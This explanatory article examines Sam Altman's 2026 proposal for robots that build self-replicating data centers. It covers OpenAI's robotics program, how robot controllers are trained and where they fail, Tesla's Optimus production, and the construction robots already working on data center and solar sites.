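# Sam Altman's plan for robots that build self-replicating data centers

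## What Altman said and what the words mean

In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint released on 29 October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the company would aim its robotics program at building data centers. A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones now train and run AI models. Altman described AI controlling robots that run chip factories, make power equipment and put up data centers, so that data centers would eventually produce more data centers. He called these self-replicating data centers and said they were "within grasp", as Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported for the technology site The Next Web.

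The interviewer was John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Sam Altman Reveals Internal Model Name Was 'Hold My Beer'* (Wright, 2026), a Gizmodo article, describes Altman sitting in a pub booth with an IPA and a Guinness. His remarks were informal and shouldn't be read as a product announcement. They were more than a passing comment, though, since the podcast's summary lists "how robotics will scale future gigawatt data centers" among the episode's main subjects, and the part on compute runs for about twelve and a half minutes.

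### What a data center holds, and why its size is in gigawatts

Compute is the industry's word for the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Physically, it consists of rows of racks, tall metal cabinets that hold the computers. The expensive part of each computer is its AI processors, mostly GPUs (chips originally designed for graphics that turned out to suit AI). Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor feed it data quickly, and a dense network of cables and switches lets thousands of processors work on one model. Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’* mentions "millions" of GPUs for the multi-gigawatt data centers that OpenAI planned with the chip designer Nvidia. Much of the rest of a site is equipment that powers and cools the racks, such as transformers and switchgear that bring in electricity, backup power,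 and pumps and chillers that carry off the heat.

In October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman listed what data centers require. Someone has to generate the electricity, put up the buildings, supply the power equipment and everything else outside the computer hall, provide capacity in a fab (a chip factory), and build the racks. Customers have to want the result and pay for it. "It's a lot of stuff all at once," he said. Automating the making of data centers would mean automating most of this list, not just the construction of the building.

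Companies measure a data center's size by the electric power it draws. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In September 2025 Newsio compared OpenAI's commitments at the time to 17 nuclear plants, or the electricity for more than 13 million American homes, which is about 765,000 homes per gigawatt. In June 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, one gigawatt could power almost three billion queries an hour, though the figure doesn't apply to long jobs by AI agents.

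Gigawatts are a useful measure of a data center's size because the power connection limits what the site can run, while a count of chips soon goes out of date as models change. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the same number also determines how much cooling the site needs. The drawback is that gigawatts measure electricity use rather than the computation customers want. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of 2026 equipment does more than a gigawatt of 2023 equipment, and compute can grow without new power lines.

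Sites of this size are recent. Until about 2025, the biggest cloud companies' data centers had a maximum capacity of a few hundred megawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). Building a gigawatt of capacity costs around $50 billion, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*.

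### The exchange with Collison

Collison asked how the compute shortage was going. Altman answered that demand for capable models at a low price "only goes one way". He has consistently argued for increasing supply. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock, he said that choosing which uses get a limited supply of compute almost always goes badly, and that the best course is "to just flood the market" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

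He then said that, to address supply, OpenAI has made its own chip, which he said performs well on intelligence per watt, and is learning to build its own data centers. Both are ordinary ways for a company that depends on scarce suppliers to take over some of their work, using human engineers and builders.

Altman brought up robots while complaining about what the field chooses to discuss. "People talk a lot about RSI as an AI that does AI research," he said, while there is "relatively little talk about self-replicating data centers". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. This loop runs in software and can move quickly, because a new model is a file that a company can copy in minutes. But hardware limits how many experiments the AI can run and how many copies can work at once. Self-replicating data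 centers would raise that limit by producing more hardware, though only as fast as people or robots can construct the buildings and make the chips.

As Constantin reported the passage, the robots would run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and build data centers. "And so we'll try to make a lot of really cheap compute," Altman concluded. The list doesn't include making more robots. If ordinary factories have to supply every robot, the robots can still speed up the building of data centers, but the size of the robot fleet depends on those factories' output, and nothing in the system fully reproduces itself. Altman had included robots that build robots when he wrote about the idea in 2025, so he may have taken that step for granted.

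Collison objected that permits and parts, not labor, hold up data centers. If a finished building stands idle because its transformers have not arrived, a cheaper and faster building crew doesn't help. According to Constantin, Altman replied that the robots could also make the scarce parts, which would end the shortage "over a long period of time".

The reply has some force. Parts are usually scarce because too few factories make them, and building and staffing a factory takes labor, so the parts shortage is partly a labor shortage. But new factories take time to build, and they need machines from other factories that have their own orders to fill. The reply also doesn't address permits, the other half of the objection. Robots cannot issue permits even if they can wind transformers, and Constantin reported no answer from Altman on this point.

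Collison asked why high prices for memory and chips had not led to more production. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman said, using Adam Smith's phrase for the way prices lead private producers to make what other people want. He said memory makers are careful because they remember almost going bankrupt after building too many factories. A year earlier, he had made a similar complaint to Stratechery about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures processors for Nvidia and its rival AMD: "I would like TSMC to just build more capacity."

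If memory makers are holding back because they fear a glut, robots would not directly make them more willing to risk their money. Robots could help indirectly, by making fabs so much cheaper to build that manufacturers would lose less in a glut, or by letting a buyer such as OpenAI build its own factories. Either would require robots that can do a large share of the work in one of the most demanding kinds of factory.

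### How firm the statement is

Altman's plan is fairly narrow. OpenAI's robotics program is building a humanoid, a robot with roughly human shape and reach, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) in Engadget. Altman intends to use the program for data centers, and he used the word "try" when he spoke about cheap compute. His forecast that self-replicating data centers are within grasp goes much further. OpenAI could complete the plan, with robots that pull cable and bolt racks to the floor, without getting close to a data center that can reproduce itself.

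"Within grasp" and "over a long period of time" also come from the same conversation. Altman probably meant the first to describe the technology and the second its effect on the shortage, in which case both can be true. Neither phrase is precise enough for later events to prove it wrong.

Accounts of the interview include no date for a first robot-built site, no budget and no prototype. They also leave open how much of the work people would still do, and "self-replicating" can cover almost any amount. A useful measure is closure, the share of a system's own parts, by value, that it can make itself. If a gigawatt data center cost $40 billion, and the robots and the factories they run reached 60 percent closure, each new data center would still need $16 billion of outside goods and would depend on suppliers' delivery times. At 99 percent closure, it would need $400 million of outside goods,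 and at 100 percent only raw materials, energy and land. Altman has not given a closure figure.

### The idea before October 2026

Altman had published the idea sixteen months earlier, in a June 2025 essay on his personal blog called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that AI tools that help scientists build better AI were already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He then described two other self-reinforcing loops. In the first, AI earns money that pays for more infrastructure. The second is physical, and he expected that before long there would be robots that make more robots and, "in some sense, datacenters that can build other datacenters".

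The essay is the closest Altman has come in print to describing a mechanism. People make the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way". Those robots then operate the entire supply chain, digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. They use it to build more robots, and the larger fleet builds more fabs and data centers. Altman framed this as a conditional, writing that if it happens, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". He did not argue that a million is the right number, or explain how robots would learn to refine minerals or run a fab. Ordinary industry has to build the first million, and everything after that depends on how much of the supply chain those robots can take over.

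Altman also concluded that as the production of data centers becomes automatic, the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". The reasoning is that the cost of an AI's answer comes from the equipment and the power to run it. If machines make the equipment with hardly any paid labor, its price falls toward the price of raw materials and energy, and the power bill is most of what remains. By October 2026 his plan also had robots building the turbines and solar panels, which would lower the power bill too. The essay says that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." In the interview, Altman instead applied the phrase "within grasp" to the machinery that is supposed to make intelligence that cheap.

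In September 2025, Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence*, a post on the same blog, that OpenAI wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He argued that 10 gigawatts of compute could perhaps find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of compute would have to pick one, a choice he did not want anyone to face. He expected the work to be extremely difficult, take years and require innovation "from chips to power to building to robotics". In the interview a year later, he described robotics as the means to the other three.

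In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI planned 30 gigawatts at a cost of about $1.4 trillion (some $47 billion per gigawatt) and hoped in time to add one gigawatt a week, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, which drew on Reuters. He thought the capital cost could eventually halve but did not explain how. He was more guarded than the headlines, saying of the weekly gigawatt, "To be clear, we're not committed to this yet," as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. He called it an "infrastructure factory" and aspired to bring the cost down to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the five-year life of the equipment.

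Altman's aspiration of a gigawatt a week amounts to 52 gigawatts a year. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $2.1 trillion a year, and at $20 billion, a little over $1 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, total capacity would stop growing at about 260 gigawatts, because each week's output would then only replace worn-out equipment. Those replacement gigawatts would cost less than the first ones because the buildings and power lines last longer.

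The weekly gigawatt and the self-replicating data center are different ideas, though Altman moves between them. A factory with a fixed output adds the same amount every year, while a system that reproduces itself grows in proportion to its size, so its growth is naturally described by its doubling time. Ignoring wear, a stock of 10 gigawatts that doubles every two years reaches 320 gigawatts after ten years. A factory that adds a gigawatt a week to the same starting stock brings it to 530 gigawatts in that time. The doubling stock catches up after about twelve years and then grows far larger. A slow self-replicating system could therefore look disappointing for a decade and still be what Altman describes.

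In July 2026 Altman discussed data centers and OpenAI's bets on compute on the podcast Invest Like The Best. A Chinese account of the interview, Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026), helps to explain why he would send robots to data centers first. Altman expected intelligence to become a commodity and OpenAI's lasting advantages to be the scale of its compute, its ability to make more, and its users' habits. He also expected robots to have their "GPT moment", when ordinary people notice a leap in what robots can do, within two or three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. A robot that impresses the public would still be some way from being able to run a fab.

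OpenAI's statement of its infrastructure policy, from the end of the same month, is much more cautious. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, wrote that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" and that OpenAI should deploy the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand". She didn't mention robots or a gigawatt a week. She described the financial loop from Altman's 2025 essay, in which better models bring more customers, whose money pays for better models and more capacity. Her examples of cheaper compute came from software. The model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped engineers rewrite the programs that serve OpenAI's models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent without any new construction.

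Friar and Altman do not contradict each other outright, since very cheap compute would probably create much credible demand. But Friar also wrote that OpenAI can "own, partner, or buy", depending on what serves the customer and makes the most economic sense. Under that rule, OpenAI would use a robot crew only when it was cheaper or faster than an ordinary contractor.

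## OpenAI's robotics program

OpenAI has not yet shown a robot that could compete with a contractor's crew. The program Altman wants to use to build data centers is the company's second attempt at robotics. OpenAI gave up the first in 2020, largely because it lacked training data, and much of its robotics work since early 2025 has been to produce that data itself.

### The robot hand and the closure

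OpenAI was working on robots years before ChatGPT. In 2017 it released Roboschool, free software for controlling simulated robots, and built a system that could learn a new task after one demonstration, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Its best-known project was Dactyl, a five-fingered robotic hand. In 2019 the company showed the hand solving a Rubik's Cube in roughly four minutes, according to Urwin's *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (2025).

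Conventional software worked out which face of the Rubik's Cube to turn next. The hard part was turning it with one robotic hand, which a neural network learned to do by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which successful attempts earn a numerical reward. The network trained in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years. OpenAI varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the real hand and cube would fall within the range covered in training. The hand could also adapt to having some of its fingers tied together or wearing a leather glove. It solved easier scrambles in about 60 percent of attempts and the hardest ones in about 20 percent.

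Accounts date the closure to either 2020 or 2021. OpenAI decided to stop in October 2020, according to a spokesperson who told VentureBeat the following summer that the decision had come "last October". The public learned of it in July 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). The trade site The Robot Report later gave July 2021 as the date of the shutdown itself.

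Zaremba said OpenAI ended the program because its methods made enormous progress where data was plentiful, and robotics lacked that data. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. But he had come to think that pretraining, in which a model first learns general patterns from a huge body of existing material, produced intelligence about 100 times more cheaply than having robots practice on their own. Altman described the choice as one of priorities. In a July 2026 interview, he said that OpenAI dropped robotics when it started on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. The two accounts are consistent, since a language model could learn from text that people had already written, while robot experience had to be newly produced.

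### Other companies' robots, then a new team

For the next few years OpenAI backed robot makers instead. It invested in and partnered with two humanoid companies, 1X Technologies and Figure AI, according to *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026). It took part in Figure's $675 million funding round in 2024. But an investor who preferred robots of other shapes told Fortune (2024) that humanoids would take "decades upon decades".

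Figure ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 and took its AI work in-house. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company has to develop a robot's hardware and AI together, according to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. OpenAI was reaching a similar conclusion as the model supplier. A company that only supplies the model depends on its partner for records of what each robot tried and what happened next.

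OpenAI restarted its robotics program in two steps. In 2024 it began hiring research engineers for a new robotics group that was about two months old, according to a Forbes report relayed by OODAloop. In January 2025 it moved into hardware, advertising for a sensor engineer, a mechanical engineer for gearboxes and motors, and a technical project manager, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*. Caitlin Kalinowski, its hardware director, announced the jobs. That month OpenAI also applied for a trademark covering "user-programmable humanoid robots". McKay's *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs* notes that the listings hinted at production of more than a million units, though the jobs were for the team's first hardware engineers. Five months later, Altman used the same number for the humanoids that would start his loop.

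Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans without court oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. She objected to how others might use OpenAI's AI, not to the robots. The news aggregator *Altman Insight Feed* listed her resignation among the program's difficulties. The program lost its most prominent hardware leader less than three months before Altman's public hiring call.

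### The San Francisco lab

OpenAI opened a robotics lab in San Francisco in February 2025, Business Insider reported in January 2026. About 100 data collectors there were teaching a robotic arm to do household tasks, according to the Business Insider report as quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. The lab had grown more than fourfold in under a year, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). Gizmochina reported that the lab ran 24 hours a day and had at least a dozen robotics engineers.

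The collectors work by teleoperation, steering the robot from a distance. They folded clothes and put bread in a toaster using GELLO controllers, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret*. A GELLO is a cheap 3D-printed copy of a robot arm, with the same arrangement of joints. The operator bends the copy, sensors read the angle of each joint, and the real arm follows. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI builds secret robotics lab to train household agents* (2026) reported that the arms came from the manufacturer Franka and that OpenAI planned a second site in Richmond, California.

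Folding laundry is a cheap and safe way for robots to practice skills they would need to build data centers. Cloth never falls the same way twice, so a robot that can fold it has learned to handle things that bend, as cables do. At the time, though, the lab's work was far from Altman's later plan. A person familiar with the company's strategy told reporters that none of OpenAI's hardware projects belonged to its core mission.

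Collecting data this way is slow. If each of 100 collectors records five useful hours a day for 250 days a year, the lab produces roughly 125,000 hours of demonstrations annually. Large language models learn from trillions of words. Reading one trillion aloud, at 150 words a minute, would take about 111 million hours, or nearly 900 years of the lab's output. The comparison is loose because an hour of robot video holds much more raw information than an hour of speech, but it helps explain why Zaremba's complaint from 2021 still applies.

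OpenAI's job listings suggest that it plans to keep expanding its robotics work. The listing for *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* describes a system of robotic stations, facilities and "a large managed workforce". The *Robotics Software Engineer* would expand the program that collects the data and evaluates the results.

### From recordings to a controller

Most robotics groups now follow roughly the same method, and OpenAI's lab and hiring fit it. The first step is to record the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the operator's next action many times a second. Someone adds a description of the task, such as "fold the towel".

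A neural network then learns to predict the operator's action from everything else. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σₜ ‖ π(oₜ, g; θ) − aₜ ‖²

Here oₜ is what the robot's sensors recorded at moment t, g is the instruction, aₜ is the action the operator took, and π is the network's prediction of that action. Researchers call this method imitation learning. The formula is known to work poorly when operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error goes down the middle and knocks the cup over. Many newer systems therefore learn the whole range of plausible actions and pick one. They also usually plan a short stretch of movement at a time, which keeps the arm from wavering.

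Developers often build the network from a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, which they then train to output movements. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model. It can recognize a screwdriver before any operator has demonstrated one, but it still has to learn to use it. Zaremba thought the first program lacked this kind of pretraining.

Learned world simulation can make the recordings more useful. A model trained on a lot of video can predict the next frames of a scene, and if it is also trained on robot recordings, it can predict what the camera would see after a given movement. Developers can then test a controller inside the model thousands of times without wearing out a robot arm, or train it on accidents that would be expensive to stage. Dactyl's simulator used physics that people had programmed, whereas this kind learns physics from examples.

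OpenAI has a particular reason to favor the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the company's robotics team grew out of a world simulation research program under Aditya Ramesh, which also took in the people from the video generator Sora after OpenAI closed the Sora app.

In the last stage, the robot practices the task, a person or another model judges the result, and reinforcement learning makes the successful movements more likely. Operators step in when the robot gets stuck, and their corrections become new training examples. Tesla's managers have described much the same sequence for the company's humanoid, Optimus. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Optimus learns the basics from human data and then practices against itself, both in simulation and in the real world.

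### Where learned control fails

Contact is the most obvious weak point. A camera cannot measure how hard two parts press together, and an ordinary GELLO records the operator's joint angles but not the force of the grip. An error of two millimeters hardly matters while an arm moves through the air, but it can bend a pin when the arm pushes a connector into a socket. World models are also weak at predicting contact, because a predicted video can show a plug fully inserted when a real one would have jammed.

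Rare situations are also a problem, because skilled operators seldom make mistakes and the recordings therefore contain few examples of recovering from one. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation the operators never encountered, where it is more likely to make another, and the errors compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that in the worst case the expected loss in performance from such mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. Corrections from operators help because they show the robot how to recover.

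Even without this snowballing, long tasks are hard because each step adds a chance of error. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. Dactyl's results show the same effect. It succeeded on 60 percent of scrambles that needed 15 turns to undo and 20 percent of those that needed 26, which works out to about 97 and 94 percent reliability per turn.

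A robot that can tell when it has failed can raise its success rate by trying again. If each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time and the robot can always retry once, it succeeds 99 percent of the time overall. For data center work, noticing a loose cable may therefore be as valuable as plugging it in correctly the first time. However, the robot can't retry if it has damaged the socket.

Success rates are also less precise when they come from few attempts. OpenAI's engineers gave Dactyl ten tries at each difficulty. Six successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, a team needs about 300 successful attempts in a row, while a demonstration video normally shows one attempt.

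In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (2025) trained models on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and tested them in 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Models already trained on many tasks needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new one as models trained from scratch. This is encouraging for OpenAI, because the estimate above implies that its lab could in a year record more than 70 times as much data as the study used. The result also suggests that training on laundry might help a robot later learn to install servers, though the study did not test transfer between such different tasks.

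Robots also appear to improve with practice on the job. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), the startup Physical Intelligence trained a model on demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra practice more than doubled the work the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, which is a real job done for a useful length of time, but it used the same machine in the same place all day, while conditions on a construction site change by the hour.

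Results on long and varied tasks were much poorer. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the system that won that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation. The system scored 26 percent, including credit for partly completed tasks, so it fully completed at most 26 percent of the tasks. All three results are from 2025, and the field changes quickly, but they indicate that the difficulty lies in combining many movements that robots can already perform one at a time.

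### What Altman announced in 2026

On 31 May 2026, Altman posted a hiring call on X for engineers in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Robotics Hiring Engineers To Manufacture Robots*. In the long run he imagined everyone having a personal robot, but the first robots would support skilled workers building infrastructure. That goal is modest, and sensible given the failure rates above, because an electrician standing nearby can deal with whatever the robot gets wrong. Five months later, on Cheeky Pint, Altman talked about robots that run the chip factories.

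Altman has also given a motive unrelated to the price of compute. According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, he said it would be a very sad future if computers could do incredible things while people were left with the physical work of making chips and building data centers for them.

Late in the summer, Altman said on the Sources podcast that OpenAI was developing both humanoids and machines for data centers. He said the company would "definitely" make a humanoid, as well as robots of other shapes. The Rundown AI attributed the word "definitely" to a TIME interview of 26 August. He made the usual argument for humanoids, that people have designed buildings and tools around the human body. Industrial work and manufacturing would come before home use.

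The argument for a human shape is weaker in a new data center than in an old house. OpenAI can have the building designed for the robot, with flat floors, wide aisles and connectors that a simple gripper can reach. Wheels are cheaper than legs and less likely to fall over. A humanoid makes more sense if one model of robot has to work on a half-finished site, in a turbine factory and in a home kitchen, because every robot then adds to the same training data and the factory can mass-produce one design.

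In October Altman gave the program its first public date. *ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (גינזבורג, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to present a prototype in 2027 and to use its robots first in factories and data centers. The Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 called the event a demo in its headline, *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026). A prototype shows that a design can work at least once, but it gives little evidence of what robots built in large numbers will cost or how long their hands will last.

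### The actuator jobs

Parvez reported that Altman thinks the robot's "brain" is harder to make than its body, but OpenAI is also hiring people to design the body's internal parts. In September 2026 Forbes counted 19 open robotics jobs in San Francisco, according to humanoid.guide. Four were for work on actuators, the units that move a robot's joints. An actuator usually combines a motor, gears or a screw that turn the motor's fast spin into slower, more forceful movement, and sensors that measure the result.

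One of the four engineers would be responsible for the motor, transmission, sensing and cooling, and would work with manufacturers on a version fit for production. Another listing, *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure*, is for someone to build the electrical side of a dynamometer, a rig that loads an actuator and measures its force and speed. OpenAI seems to want joints of its own design, since a company that wanted to put its software into another company's robot would not need most of this. It is also far enough along to need equipment to test them.

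Actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Forbes. If a humanoid has $20,000 worth of parts and half of that goes to 30 actuators outside its hands, each actuator can cost about $330. A million such robots would need 30 million of these actuators, all with precise gears or screws and most with strong magnets. Few suppliers make the best gears and screws, and China processes most of the rare earth metals for the magnets.

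Actuator design matters for Altman's loop because robots can assemble actuators long before they can make the magnets inside them. If OpenAI designs an actuator that is easy to assemble and needs less exotic material, it removes some of the outside purchases that would limit the fleet's growth. Cheap actuators could therefore help the plan as much as better AI, at least once the AI is good enough to make the robots useful.

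### Tesla's Optimus and the distance to volume

Tesla's experience with its Optimus humanoid is the best available guide to what comes after a prototype. Tesla announced Optimus about five years before starting production and missed a target of about 10,000 robots in 2025. Koetsier (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called humanoids "the hardest product to scale manufacturing". Tesla already had car factories, motor engineers and battery suppliers when it began, none of which OpenAI has.

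On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that its factory in Fremont, California, had begun production and finished its first production-quality robots. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year and is preparing another in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million. The company did not disclose how many it had made, according to 易 (2026), *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Musk told investors that the Fremont line would take at least another year to reach its full speed of 20,000 robots a week. He did not expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027.

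The reasons he gave apply to OpenAI too. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so production can go only as fast as the slowest supplier. Tesla has settled most of the electromechanical design, but the hands are still a problem because they need custom gears and may not be durable enough. The AI also needs a lot of work before the robot is useful at open-ended tasks. A data center robot would need good hands and AI most, because it would have to plug in equipment as well as walk to the racks.

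Tesla plans to address the shortage of data by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots and having them practice many different tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Its cars collected driving data from their owners' trips, but no such fleet of humanoids exists. Ten thousand robots practicing ten hours a day would produce 100,000 hours of experience daily, close to what OpenAI's lab might record in a year. Most of it would be clumsy attempts, which are much less useful per hour than skilled demonstrations. But if practice is what robots need, a company with a factory has a large advantage over one with 100 people and some robot arms. This is probably the best explanation for OpenAI's decision to make its own robots.

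Altman's 2025 essay describes people building the first million humanoids by conventional means. Tesla's Fremont line would need about a year to make a million if it reached full speed in October 2027, the earliest that Musk's estimate allows, and those robots would be Tesla's, not OpenAI's. OpenAI hired its first hardware engineers for robots in 2025. At Tesla's pace, it would start its own production line around 2030. It might be quicker, because suppliers have learned much from Tesla and its Chinese rivals, and global shipments of humanoids rose 272 percent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could also begin with a simpler wheeled machine that does a few jobs inside a data center, which Altman's "Both" does not rule out.

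## What robots can do on data center building sites today

Robots already help build data centers and the solar farms that power them, though OpenAI did not make these robots and hardly any are humanoid. Most are heavy machines that repeat one outdoor job. Human crews still do almost all the electrical and cooling work, which accounts for much of the construction cost.

### How many workers a large site needs

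In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of capacity at PORTS-Pike, a campus planned around a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. The figure covers only power for the computers, not for cooling. OpenAI (2026) expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years, through 2032, and 2,500 permanent jobs. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028. Construction of the first phase was due to ramp up only in 2026, according to Allwork.Space.

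Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) puts the number of construction jobs at "up to" 35,000, but OpenAI did not say how long each would last. If all 35,000 jobs lasted the full six years, building the campus would take 210,000 worker-years, or about 26,000 per gigawatt. If each lasted one year, it would take about 4,400 per gigawatt.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, suggests a figure nearer the low end. It had just over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and later about 6,000, according to Construction Owners. A report quoted by Gizmodo estimated that new data centers in Texas would take 11.8 million hours of work, with a peak of 2,892 jobs. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about two years of work for each job at the peak. At the same ratio, Abilene's 6,000 workers imply 12,000 worker-years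 for its planned 1.5 gigawatts, or 8,000 per gigawatt.

Running a data center takes far fewer people than building one. PORTS-Pike would have 14 construction jobs for each permanent one, and Abilene expects a permanent staff of about 300. A robot that replaces failed servers may shorten breakdowns, but it cannot save much labor, so large labor savings would have to come from construction.

### Digging, piles and solar panels

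Surveyors and equipment operators first clear and level the land. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images to track Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where clearing began in December 2024, foundations were under way by October 2025, and the first two buildings had roofs by April 2026. Faster groundwork could therefore save months on a large site.

Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco startup, fits ordinary excavators with sensors and a computer so they can dig with nobody in the cab. In August 2026, after a year of tests under human supervision, it announced that they were doing this on active American construction sites, Construction Dive reported. Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* lists a water treatment plant in Nevada and two large earthmoving projects. Bedrock did not say that any of them was for a data center.

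One of the projects involves 1.2 million cubic yards of earth, but The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* says this is the size of the whole job, not the amount the robots dug. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports how much Bedrock's excavators moved at a factory site in the Southwest, which was more than 65,000 cubic yards. That is about 5 percent of the volume of the larger job, and people drove the trucks that the robots loaded. Digging suits robots because the software can compare the ground with a digital model of the finished site, and the excavator can make another pass if the bucket leaves a bump.

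Robots that drive piles, the steel posts that hold up solar panels, are closer to routine use. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ten 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are working on a solar farm for Hyperion. By the company's figures, they drive nearly 1,000 piles a day and do more than half of the pile driving there.

That works out to about 100 piles a day per machine. pv magazine (2023) reported Built Robotics' estimate that its pile driver could install 300 a day with a crew of two, compared with 100 for a conventional crew. At Hyperion, each robot seems to work about as fast as an ordinary crew. The ground is swampy, as ServerNews' *Meta✴ отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (2026) noted, and some of the ten machines may be drilling holes instead of driving piles. The robots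 can still save labor if each needs fewer people. Built Robotics' chief executive told theCUBE that a customer's study had found that the robots doubled the number of piles installed per hour of labor.

Blattner, a large builder of solar and wind farms across the United States, signed a three-year agreement to use dozens of the robots, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). This agreement is the strongest sign that the machines are useful. Blattner and Built Robotics had already worked together on five projects. Blattner wanted to make up for labor shortages in remote places, according to ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects*.

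Other robots put the panels on the piles. In Southern California, machines from the power company AES installed 100 megawatts of panels at one a minute. Crews using them placed as many as 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate, according to Energy Central's *This friendly robot just installed 100 MW of solar power*. Sixty panels an hour at 24 per person works out to two or three people per robot. A rival system from Terabase Energy has finished its field tests and is on sale, according to Electrek's *A 24/7 solar farm-building robot just hit the market*.

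Doubling the rate saves less labor than it might seem to. If each panel produces 550 watts, 100 megawatts requires about 180,000 panels. Placing them would take about 7,600 worker-hours at 24 panels an hour and about 15,200 at half that speed. The robots would therefore have saved around four worker-years, and placing panels was never a large part of the work.

### Foundations, steel and floors

To build the data center itself, crews dig footings, tie steel reinforcing bars into cages and pour concrete over them. Ironworkers then bolt the frame together while a crane holds each beam in place. Several companies have tried robots that tie reinforcing bars or drill into ceilings. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* found that these robots had not reached large-scale use, while trials in groundworks and roadworks had gone better. McKinsey blames the sites, where the layout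 keeps changing, people and machines are always moving, and network connections are often poor.

Robots become useful again once the building has a flat concrete floor. Dusty Robotics makes a small wheeled machine that prints the floor plan at full size on the concrete, so workers can see where walls and equipment go without measuring. Sukel (2025) reported for the American Society of Civil Engineers that Cynthia Brosque, who teaches construction robotics at Stanford, counts this machine and Canvas's drywall-finishing robots among the field's successes.

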